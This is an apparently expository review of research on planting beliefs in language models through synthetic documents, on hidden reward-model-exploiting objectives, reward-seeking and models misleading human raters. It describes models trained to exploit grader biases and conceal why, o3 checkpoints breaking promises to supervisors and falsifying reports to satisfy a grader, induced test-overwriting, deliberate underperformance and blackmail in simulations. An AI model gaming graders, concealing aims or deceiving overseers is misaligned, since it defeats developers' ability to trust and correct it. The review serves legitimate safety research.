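*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers first write several paragraphs about a world in which a false claim is true, including evidence for the claim and its consequences. A language model then lists the kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It comes up with ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them.

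In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text, as in its original training. They put a short tag before each invented document. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the claim when answering unrelated questions.

The researchers say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as it treats things it learned in ordinary training. One false claim they used was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks don't mention the claim, but their answers would be different if it were true. Across 24 false claims, the trained models usually answered in line with the claim, except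 when it was blatantly false.

Stating the claim in the prompt also changed the answers to such questions. But prompted models often abandoned the claim when the researchers told them to reason from first principles or when a second model argued against it, while models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim.

The method works less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended.

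### An Oxford study that never happened

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used such documents to teach a model about its graders. They invented a study from the University of Oxford, supposedly published in December 2024, that had found 52 biases in the reward models of 20 AI companies. For example, reward models supposedly:

- prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it does not belong in the dish
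- prefer numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days"
- prefer answers that give a country's population in brackets whenever they mention the country
- mark down health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents set in this world. In one, a food blogger tries out AI-generated fusion recipes after reading about the chocolate finding. In another, a fictional Berkeley study of programmers cites the Oxford work. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them and then gave it multiple-choice questions about the study. It assigned an average probability of 90 per cent to the right answers, compared with 42 per cent before training.

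Though odd, these claims were probably among the easier ones to implant, because a model has little prior knowledge of how reward models score chocolate. The background story made clear that the biases did not reflect what users wanted, so a model that acted on them would be giving users something it had learned they disliked.

### Training on 47 biases and testing five

Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. They first told it to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in private. They kept the final answers, removed the instruction and the plan, and fine-tuned the model on 74,177 of the resulting conversations. Next, they ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a simulated reward model rewarded each of the 47 biases that an answer exploited. The reward did not depend on the quality of the answers, which became increasingly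 incoherent if training continued longer.

The other five biases appeared in the documents but not in the rewards. Four were preferences for colour words in Spanish answers, compliments in Chinese ones, an extra rhyme about the task after a poem, and advice to call the American emergency number in discussions of law. The fifth was a penalty for mentioning climate change in discussions of the environment. The researchers tried to remove every fine-tuning conversation in which one of these biases could have applied, for instance by removing all the Spanish ones.

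The researchers measured how often the model showed a habit when it had the opportunity, such as the share of its recipes that contained chocolate. The last column shows results for a model that had the same training without the documents.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases | 5 held-out biases, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 17% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% | – |
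| After fine-tuning on examples | 33% | 34% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% | 20% |

The rates start well above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. The held-out biases rose by an average of 28 points with the documents and 3 points without them, so the documents account for most of the increase. One unusual bias among the five could raise the average by at most 20 points, so at least two must have become more common. Marks and colleagues found a similar pattern when they held out two other sets of five.

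The documents changed the model's behaviour very little before the training on examples began, partly because the tag in front of each document kept the model's ordinary answers separate from what it had read. When the researchers left out the tag, the documents alone made the habits more common.

The filter also missed a few conversations that showed a held-out bias, which the researchers found when they read through the fine-tuning data. The model without documents was fine-tuned on the same conversations and hardly learned the held-out biases, but it also learned the 47 trained biases less well. The documents might have made it easier to learn from the stray examples. To test this, Marks and colleagues trained another model with only the documents and reinforcement learning, and the held-out biases still became more common. The reinforcement learning could still have taught the held-out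 biases slightly, by rewarding answers that happened to combine one with a trained bias.

### The Llama replication

Few outside researchers could examine a modified version of Claude, so *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) replicated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. The replication used the same documents without the tag, but replaced the later stages with DPO, which trains the model directly on comparisons between responses.

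For each of many ordinary chat prompts, the model wrote six answers. It wrote four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward-model score and a planning section that began by recalling the Oxford study, and the other two with neither. A language model then counted how many of the biases each answer exploited. The researchers paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest, and trained the model to prefer the former, without showing it the instruction or the plan. They rewarded 46 biases and held out five, again removing any data in which a held-out bias applied. In a further stage, they used the one remaining bias to train the model to conceal the reason for its habits.

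Each test question gave a bias an obvious opportunity to appear where it would look out of place. For the chocolate bias, for example, one question asked for a Caesar salad dressing. The test covered five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 questions for each. DPO made both groups of biases considerably more common. Sheshadri and colleagues present the rates only as graphs, and their questions were more leading than the ordinary chat prompts in the original study, so the sizes of the effects in the two studies can't be compared.

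### Why comparisons spread further than examples

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried plain fine-tuning, in which the model imitated the high-scoring answers from the same data. It learned the trained biases, but it used the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents.

They suggest that the filter caused this. To remove a conversation, the classifier had to detect that a held-out bias could have applied, which is harder than detecting that an answer exploits it. Some conversations in which the model did not exploit an applicable bias therefore probably stayed in the data. Suppose a user asks in Spanish for a soup recipe, and the high-scoring answer contains chocolate but no colour word. A model that imitates this answer learns to add chocolate and to write Spanish without colour words.

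DPO learns from the contrast between a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. It increases

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this stage. If neither soup recipe has a colour word, making such answers more likely raises both terms about equally and gains nothing. Chocolate appears in only one of them, so the model learns to add it. Over many pairs, what the winners have in common is that they exploit whichever bias applies, and the model can extend that pattern to biases missing from the data.

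This account is reasonable, but Sheshadri and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. It also has to explain the opposite result in the original study, where plain fine-tuning after a similar filter raised the held-out biases from 20 to 34 per cent. The tag may partly explain the difference. Claude's habits were still close to their normal level when fine-tuning began, but Llama had read the documents without a tag and may already have been using the held-out biases more than usual, so their rate had more room to fall. Fine-tuning Llama again with a stricter filter, and with and without the tag, would separate these explanations.

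### Biases described only in the prompt

The spread to held-out biases has more than one possible explanation. In a post also titled *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the original team argue that the 52 habits have nothing in common except that the model knows reward models favour them, so a model that adopts new ones must be pursuing a high score. But the habits also all come from the fictional Oxford study, and a model might have learned to act out whatever that study describes, without any general tendency to please its grader.

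A bias that the documents never mentioned can help tell these apart. Marks and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like a particular feature, such as code blocks or the word "riveting". They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer contained that feature. Since a model might copy any preference it has just read about, they repeated the test with articles that attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. The score is the rate at which the feature appeared in the reward-model test minus the rate in the tests with other groups. If the model used "riveting" in 30 per cent of answers after reading that reward models like it, and in 20 per cent after reading that the other groups do, the score would be 10 points.

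The score rose by 11 points over training in the original model, but Sheshadri and colleagues found only a small increase in Llama, with largely overlapping margins of error. The replication therefore supports the narrower conclusion that training a model to exploit some of the biases in the documents leads it to exploit others in the same documents. It gives little support to the idea that Llama would exploit any flaw it learned about.

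Even the 11 points are hard to interpret, because the score also rose, though by less on average, in the models that Marks and colleagues trained without the documents. The researchers could not explain that rise. Part of the effect may come from rewarding strange habits in general.

Evidence from inside the models does not show which explanation is correct either. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components. One component was active when Llama quoted a population, wrote a needless decimal or recommended a film, and also when it processed the invented documents. This suggests that the habits share a mechanism, but both explanations predict that. The component also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama. Marks and colleagues strengthened and weakened similar components in the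 Claude model and found large effects on the habits, though for some biases the effect was the opposite of the one expected.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known habits to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own habits. The Llama replication named 16 of the 52 biases in response to 100 general questions with the add-on, including one held-out bias, and two without it. It never said that it was trying to get a high reward-model score. It may have had no such general aim, but the add-on had been trained on models that each had only one behaviour to report, and the replication had been trained to conceal any such aim. Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model conflicting beliefs about what its grader rewards and what its developers want, then seeing which it follows.

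### Documents without training to exploit

Both teams rewarded their models for exploiting most of the biases. Their results show that a model can act on a belief about its grader in cases where it wasn't rewarded for doing so, but only after extensive training on similar cases. They don't show that a model would start exploiting such a belief without such training.

Hu, Wright and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), which they describe as preliminary work. They wrote two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set describes Claude as always reward hacking when it can, and Anthropic's training environments as full of loopholes. The other describes Claude as never reward hacking, and the environments as secure. Neither set contains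 a worked example of reward hacking.

The researchers trained several models on each set, using models that had not yet learned to act as chatbots. They then gave the models tasks that invited a little cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. Exaggerating the phone's features or leaving out reported problems counted as reward hacking. The prompt included a few examples of honest work.

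| Model | No documents | Documents in which Claude cheats | Documents in which it never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Training on documents that described cheating roughly doubled how often the largest model cheated, without any rewarded examples of cheating. Reasoning about how to maximise reward, which the models wrote in a private scratchpad, rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent. But the second-largest model did not cheat more after training on these documents, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why. The smallest did not cheat less after training on the other documents, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task.

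More serious cheating was rare. In a separate test, the researchers gave Haiku programming problems along with the grading code, which contained a loophole. After training on the documents that described cheating and brief training in how to format answers, Haiku tried to overwrite the grading test in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent without the documents.

More realistic chatbot training removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or nearly zero, as did most of the extra deception. In one version of the training, however, deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent without the documents. Milder effects sometimes lasted. Models that had read about cheating still cheated slightly more, though some of these differences could be due to chance, and after several kinds of training they still agreed more with users' political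 views. Hu and colleagues tested each kind of training separately and expect a developer's full training sequence to remove more of these effects.

Two features of the design limit what can be concluded about graders. The documents described Claude's character as well as its training environments, so a model might have cheated because it had learned that Claude tends to cheat, without considering where the loopholes were. Training on documents that described only the environments would test this. The researchers also used about 150 million tokens of text for the set that described cheating, and trained on it three times at the end of the model's initial training. Published research on reward-model flaws makes up a much smaller share of a model's usual training data. For this reason, Hu and colleagues do not see an immediate danger, but they suggest that more capable models might pick up such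 facts from ordinary training data.

### What a planted belief does to later training

A belief that has little visible effect may still matter once a model is trained with rewards. Hu and colleagues took models that chatbot training had left rarely reasoning about reward, and trained them in an environment that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the rest.

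Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this interaction in Llama 3.3 70B, using programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learn to cheat on such problems can start to behave badly in other settings, for example by blackmailing someone in a simulated office. Telling the model in the prompt that cheating is acceptable during training can prevent this. To test whether documents could also prevent it, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses.

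The model adopted the belief, by the usual tests. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. It also learned to cheat sooner and more reliably, and nearly every run did so within 10 to 15 training steps. This fits the results from CHERRL and from Lyu and colleagues, because knowing about a loophole makes the first attempt more likely.

But the documents did not prevent the bad behaviour elsewhere. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the runs with neither the documents nor the reassuring prompt. The reassuring prompt kept scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misconduct. When they instead used documents to link reward hacking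 with particular ethical positions, a connection that was new to the model, the models that learned to cheat adopted those positions.

The claims in the Oxford documents were easier to teach, since a bias toward chocolate in recipes contradicts nothing important that a model knows about reward models. If a planted belief conflicts with what the model has already learned about its graders, the model could pass a knowledge test like the one Marks and colleagues used, but the belief could still affect training in a way the researchers didn't intend.

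## Testing whether a model follows the grader or its developers

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same way as a model that tries to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They used invented documents to give models conflicting beliefs about what the grader and the developers want. Unlike Marks and colleagues, they never rewarded the models for acting on those beliefs.

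### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches a model in use. In an example from the team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

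A model can reward hack without considering its grader. For instance, it may have learned a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp had no concept of a rater, so it was not reward-seeking. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may write honest, working code because it expects the grader to check, but it might stop if it expected no check.

### Why one planted belief is not enough

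Suppose researchers train a model on documents saying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and the model starts using them instead of ordinary loops. It may be trying to please the grader. It may also be trying to please users, having inferred that they like comprehensions too. Or the documents may have made it more likely to use comprehensions just by mentioning them.

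In early trials, Højmark and colleagues ran into the second problem, which they call belief transfer. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional European Union law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want code that complies with the law, so it wrote list comprehensions. Models in these trials changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not use the size of the change to tell whom a model was trying to please.

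### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The remedy is to fine-tune two copies of the same model. The first copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions, and that a rival authority $D$, such as the users, prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. The second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers record the rate $R$ at which each one uses the feature:

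$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the grader gap is 50 points. If the model followed the users instead, these rates would be reversed and the gap would be −50. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more by the same amount and the gap would stay at zero.

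A gap in percentage points has little room to grow when a model already uses a feature almost always or almost never. When averaging over several features, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 84 per cent.

The researchers tested three coding-style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles an error or stops. The authorities were the grader, OpenAI's leadership, the worldwide community of developers who use language models, and EU law. The researchers expected EU law to matter least.

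Each claim about an authority appeared in about 4,600 documents, and Højmark and colleagues trained each copy of a model on two opposing claims of equal length. They left out the tag and the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used. In early trials, models could answer questions about the claims but often ignored them while coding. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behaved, so a model could not simply imitate behavior it had read about, as it could have with Hu and colleagues' documents about cheating.

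### Tests on models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. When they set the grader against the users, for example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader by 81 points.

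The method did less well on three other coding tests, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its aim less thoroughly than the other two. Compared with the original model, its gap still moved towards the users on all four tests. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change between two versions of a model than at establishing whom a single model follows. Small differences in how convincing the documents are could also favour one authority, but the same documents would affect both versions.

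Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a more independent check. It had trained them on programming problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap for list comprehensions in these models and in the original versions, averaging over the three rival authorities. Redwood's training had raised the gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights.

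Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward hacking faster and reasoned about reward more openly, which is consistent with the difference. But all the documents were about OpenAI, and a model from another company may have little reason to follow OpenAI's grader or leadership. This could partly explain the small gap in Kimi K2.5.

### The gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results may not hold for the o3 that OpenAI released.

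The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two opposite sets of beliefs. They gave these copies 14 coding tests. Ten of the tests involved an ethical problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

On average, the gaps in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority it was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that each grader gap was larger at the late checkpoint, where 0.5 means a rise and a fall were equally likely.

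| Test | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For pairs without the grader, the probabilities for the average were 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98. The 0.98 was for the pair comparing users with EU law, so that gap probably grew too, though not by much.

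These probabilities account for chance differences between answers, but not between fine-tuning runs, and the researchers fine-tuned each copy only once. The 14 tests also used the same copies, so one unusual copy could affect all of them. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by no more than four points, but the five runs shared more than 80 per cent of their documents. The best reason to believe the trend is that it appeared against all three rivals, each of which needed its own set of copies.

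The late checkpoint may have followed the grader more because it recalled the documents more often. Højmark and colleagues examined the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning in the ten tests with an ethical problem. Among these, about 1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers mentioned a preference from the documents, compared with about 11 per cent of the late checkpoint's. They then repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The average gap still grew, but in those ten tests this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers.

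When asked directly, the checkpoints could usually name the preferences of both authorities, but while coding they wrote almost exclusively about the grader's. Restricting the analysis to answers that recall one preference does not rule out belief transfer, because a model that does not recall what users want could still assume that they agree with the grader.

### Keeping a promise

The researchers next replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

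In the first test, the model needed a file-editing tool to complete a programming task. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
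| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy in the first column. Believing that the grader rewards completion therefore barely changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. Perhaps the late checkpoint had already learned to expect a reward for finishing the task. In one answer, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and broke the promise.

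At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the original model. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made both copies more honest. This effect cancels out when the two copies are compared, but in a study of only one copy it would have looked like a response to the grader.

In the second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. Again, the difference between the two copies was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

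The honesty results are harder to dismiss than the style results, because a model has no obvious reason to think its developers would approve of it breaking a promise. But the honesty results come from two tests that closely resemble the situations in the documents.

### Putting the preferences in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried describing the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which avoids the fine-tuning. When they also ordered a model to please one authority above all, they could correctly identify that authority from the gaps. Without such an order, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints sided with the grader, but the gap did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one and often shrank.

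The model's visible behaviour also changed little in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. The two checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompt version can detect reward-seeking but cannot measure how it changes. One reason they give is that the result contradicts their expectation that reward-seeking grows with training, which is a weak argument because they set out to test whether it does. Their other reasons are better. An explicit conflict between authorities looks like a test, and a model may respond with whatever it thinks the testers want. In one example, a model called the grader's stated preference a trap and followed the leadership. The late checkpoint also reasoned more about being tested and was worse at following prompt instructions in general,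 which could shrink its gap.

Fine-tuning can plant beliefs without leaving an obvious clue in the prompt, but the test still depends on the model not recognising those beliefs as false. An automated search of about 80,000 answers, followed by manual checks, found one in which a model wondered whether the information might be a distraction. The search could find only doubts that a model had written down.

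### What the gap leaves open

The authorities in these experiments are partly fictional. OpenAI's leadership has no known policy on quotation marks, and a model might find it easier to believe that a grader checks such details than that executives do. To test this, the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The late checkpoint's ratings were lower for all the authorities, by less than one point on a 20-point scale, so the grader's documents had not become much more believable than the rest. Højmark and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated opinion of a document may not match how strongly the document affects it.

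Most of the results also concern simple style choices in short programs, such as which quotation marks to use. These choices barely affect the quality of the program, and a model might behave differently if following the grader's preferences made its work worse.

The gap measures sensitivity to a belief, not to an actual error in the reward. Neither copy received a reward for its style, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would find a real error during training, how soon, or how much quality would suffer. A model may have a large gap and never learn that its grader has a particular bias, or have a small gap and still exploit a bias by trial and error.

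A large gap also doesn't explain why a model follows the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, distinguishes a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to serve another goal, such as protecting a long-term goal. The second would be more worrying, because it might stop trying to please graders once they had no power over that goal. The follow-up suggests changing a model's beliefs about what happens if it displeases the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the motives further, arguing that several motives similar to a desire for reward are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

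Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief. The researchers once fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 to believe that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes underperformed, but because it believed that the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer able to do well. The follow-up recommends comparing each model's answers before and after fine-tuning on a wide range of unrelated prompts. Højmark and colleagues did not make this comparison.

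The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and the first attempt to find it in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced its behaviour enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that they needed many adjustments to get reliable results, and that a null result on a new model would therefore be hard to interpret. Training a version of Olmo to please its grader would help distinguish these explanations. If the method failed to detect that aim too, the set-up would probably be at fault.

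## Experiments with human raters

Experimenters can't control a person's errors as precisely as a script's. They can plant an error by telling raters to favour a chosen feature, or induce errors by giving raters too little time or hiding part of the task. They can also observe the errors people make without any intervention, as Christiano and colleagues did when they compared contractors with an error-free script. Induced and observed errors are harder to study than planted ones because researchers don't know in advance which features raters will overvalue.

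### How often people prefer flattering answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested whether people prefer a correct answer to a convincing but false one that agrees with the user. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowd-workers judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong. The workers could not use the internet or other fact-checking tools, so the experiment's design caused some of their errors. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible.

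The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human judgements, had the same weakness. It preferred an answer that agreed with a user's misconception to a correction that gave no reasons 95 per cent of the time, though this may partly reflect a preference for detail. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing answer, but on the most plausible misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45 per cent of the time.

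The test was hard because the workers faced something like the output of a policy already optimised to flatter. For each misconception, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers that agreed with it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. However, the workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, which probably made them better judges than the users would have been.

Sharma and colleagues did not train a policy on these workers' choices, but they did examine errors in existing training data, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowd-workers. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer won. Truthful answers also had an advantage, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. For example, models repeated a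 user's mistake about who wrote a poem less often with best-of-n sampling but more often during reinforcement learning.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated this kind of analysis on three datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users who compared two models' answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An AI judge rated how far each answer agreed with the user:

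| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference is harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

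These errors were observed rather than planted, and the analysis does not hold other features of the answers constant. Raters may have preferred the more agreeable answers for other reasons, as raters did with the answers containing "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' human labelling check.

### Policies that misled people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training can make a policy better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right. They chose two tasks with known solutions so they could check people's judgments.

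In the first task, a policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons.

In the second task, a policy based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

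The researchers then recruited people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. All earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which version of the policy had produced an output. The time limits caused errors, but the researchers did not tell anyone what to favour.

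True accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, but people's verdicts did:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

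The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting.

In the first row, the error rate after training is higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Errors also rose by 15.6 points, while approval rose by only 6.0. Each extra approval of a wrong answer adds equally to both figures, so if accuracy stayed the same, the readers must also have rejected more correct answers than before, with the increase equal to about 5 per cent of all outputs. Training had made the arguments harder to judge as well as more persuasive.

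Lack of effort does not explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90 per cent of the participants made more errors after the policy was trained.

Before training, the question-answering policy often made its errors easy to spot by inventing irrelevant evidence or switching sides halfway through an argument. After training, it invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued consistently for one answer. The programming policy learned to write less readable code, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests, while the original policy's passed 58.3 per cent. But the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original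 policy's failed the first.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem, but the comparison is imperfect for question answering. The correctness reward did not depend on the arguments, which remained unconvincing, and people often answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as disapproval. A better comparison would reward persuasive arguments only when they supported the right answer.

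### Why a person is harder to fool than a reward model

The policies in this experiment never received feedback from the people who later judged them. During training, a policy can try thousands of outputs against a reward model and repeat whatever scores well, including things no person would like. For instance, the reward model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy studied gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words, but a person who noticed them would probably just think the answer looked odd. A policy can mislead people as well only if it finds an error that they share with the reward model. These shared errors are more dangerous, because developers who read samples of the output may not notice them.

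In the programming task, the researchers planted an error in the reward, modelled on one they had observed in people. The reward imitated people's habit of running a few simple tests. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, a correlation almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a cue, but was little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own programming model. The two models differ in several ways, but the result suggests that a detector tested on planted misbehaviour may not catch misbehaviour that develops in training.

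### A dispute over missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the code may explain much of the result. The reward models were not given the passage when they scored an argument about it, so they could reward the argument for sounding convincing without being able to check it against the text.

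The policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues checked these openings with GPT-4o, it classified 86 to 88 per cent as not containing enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they reran the original training, the policies chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

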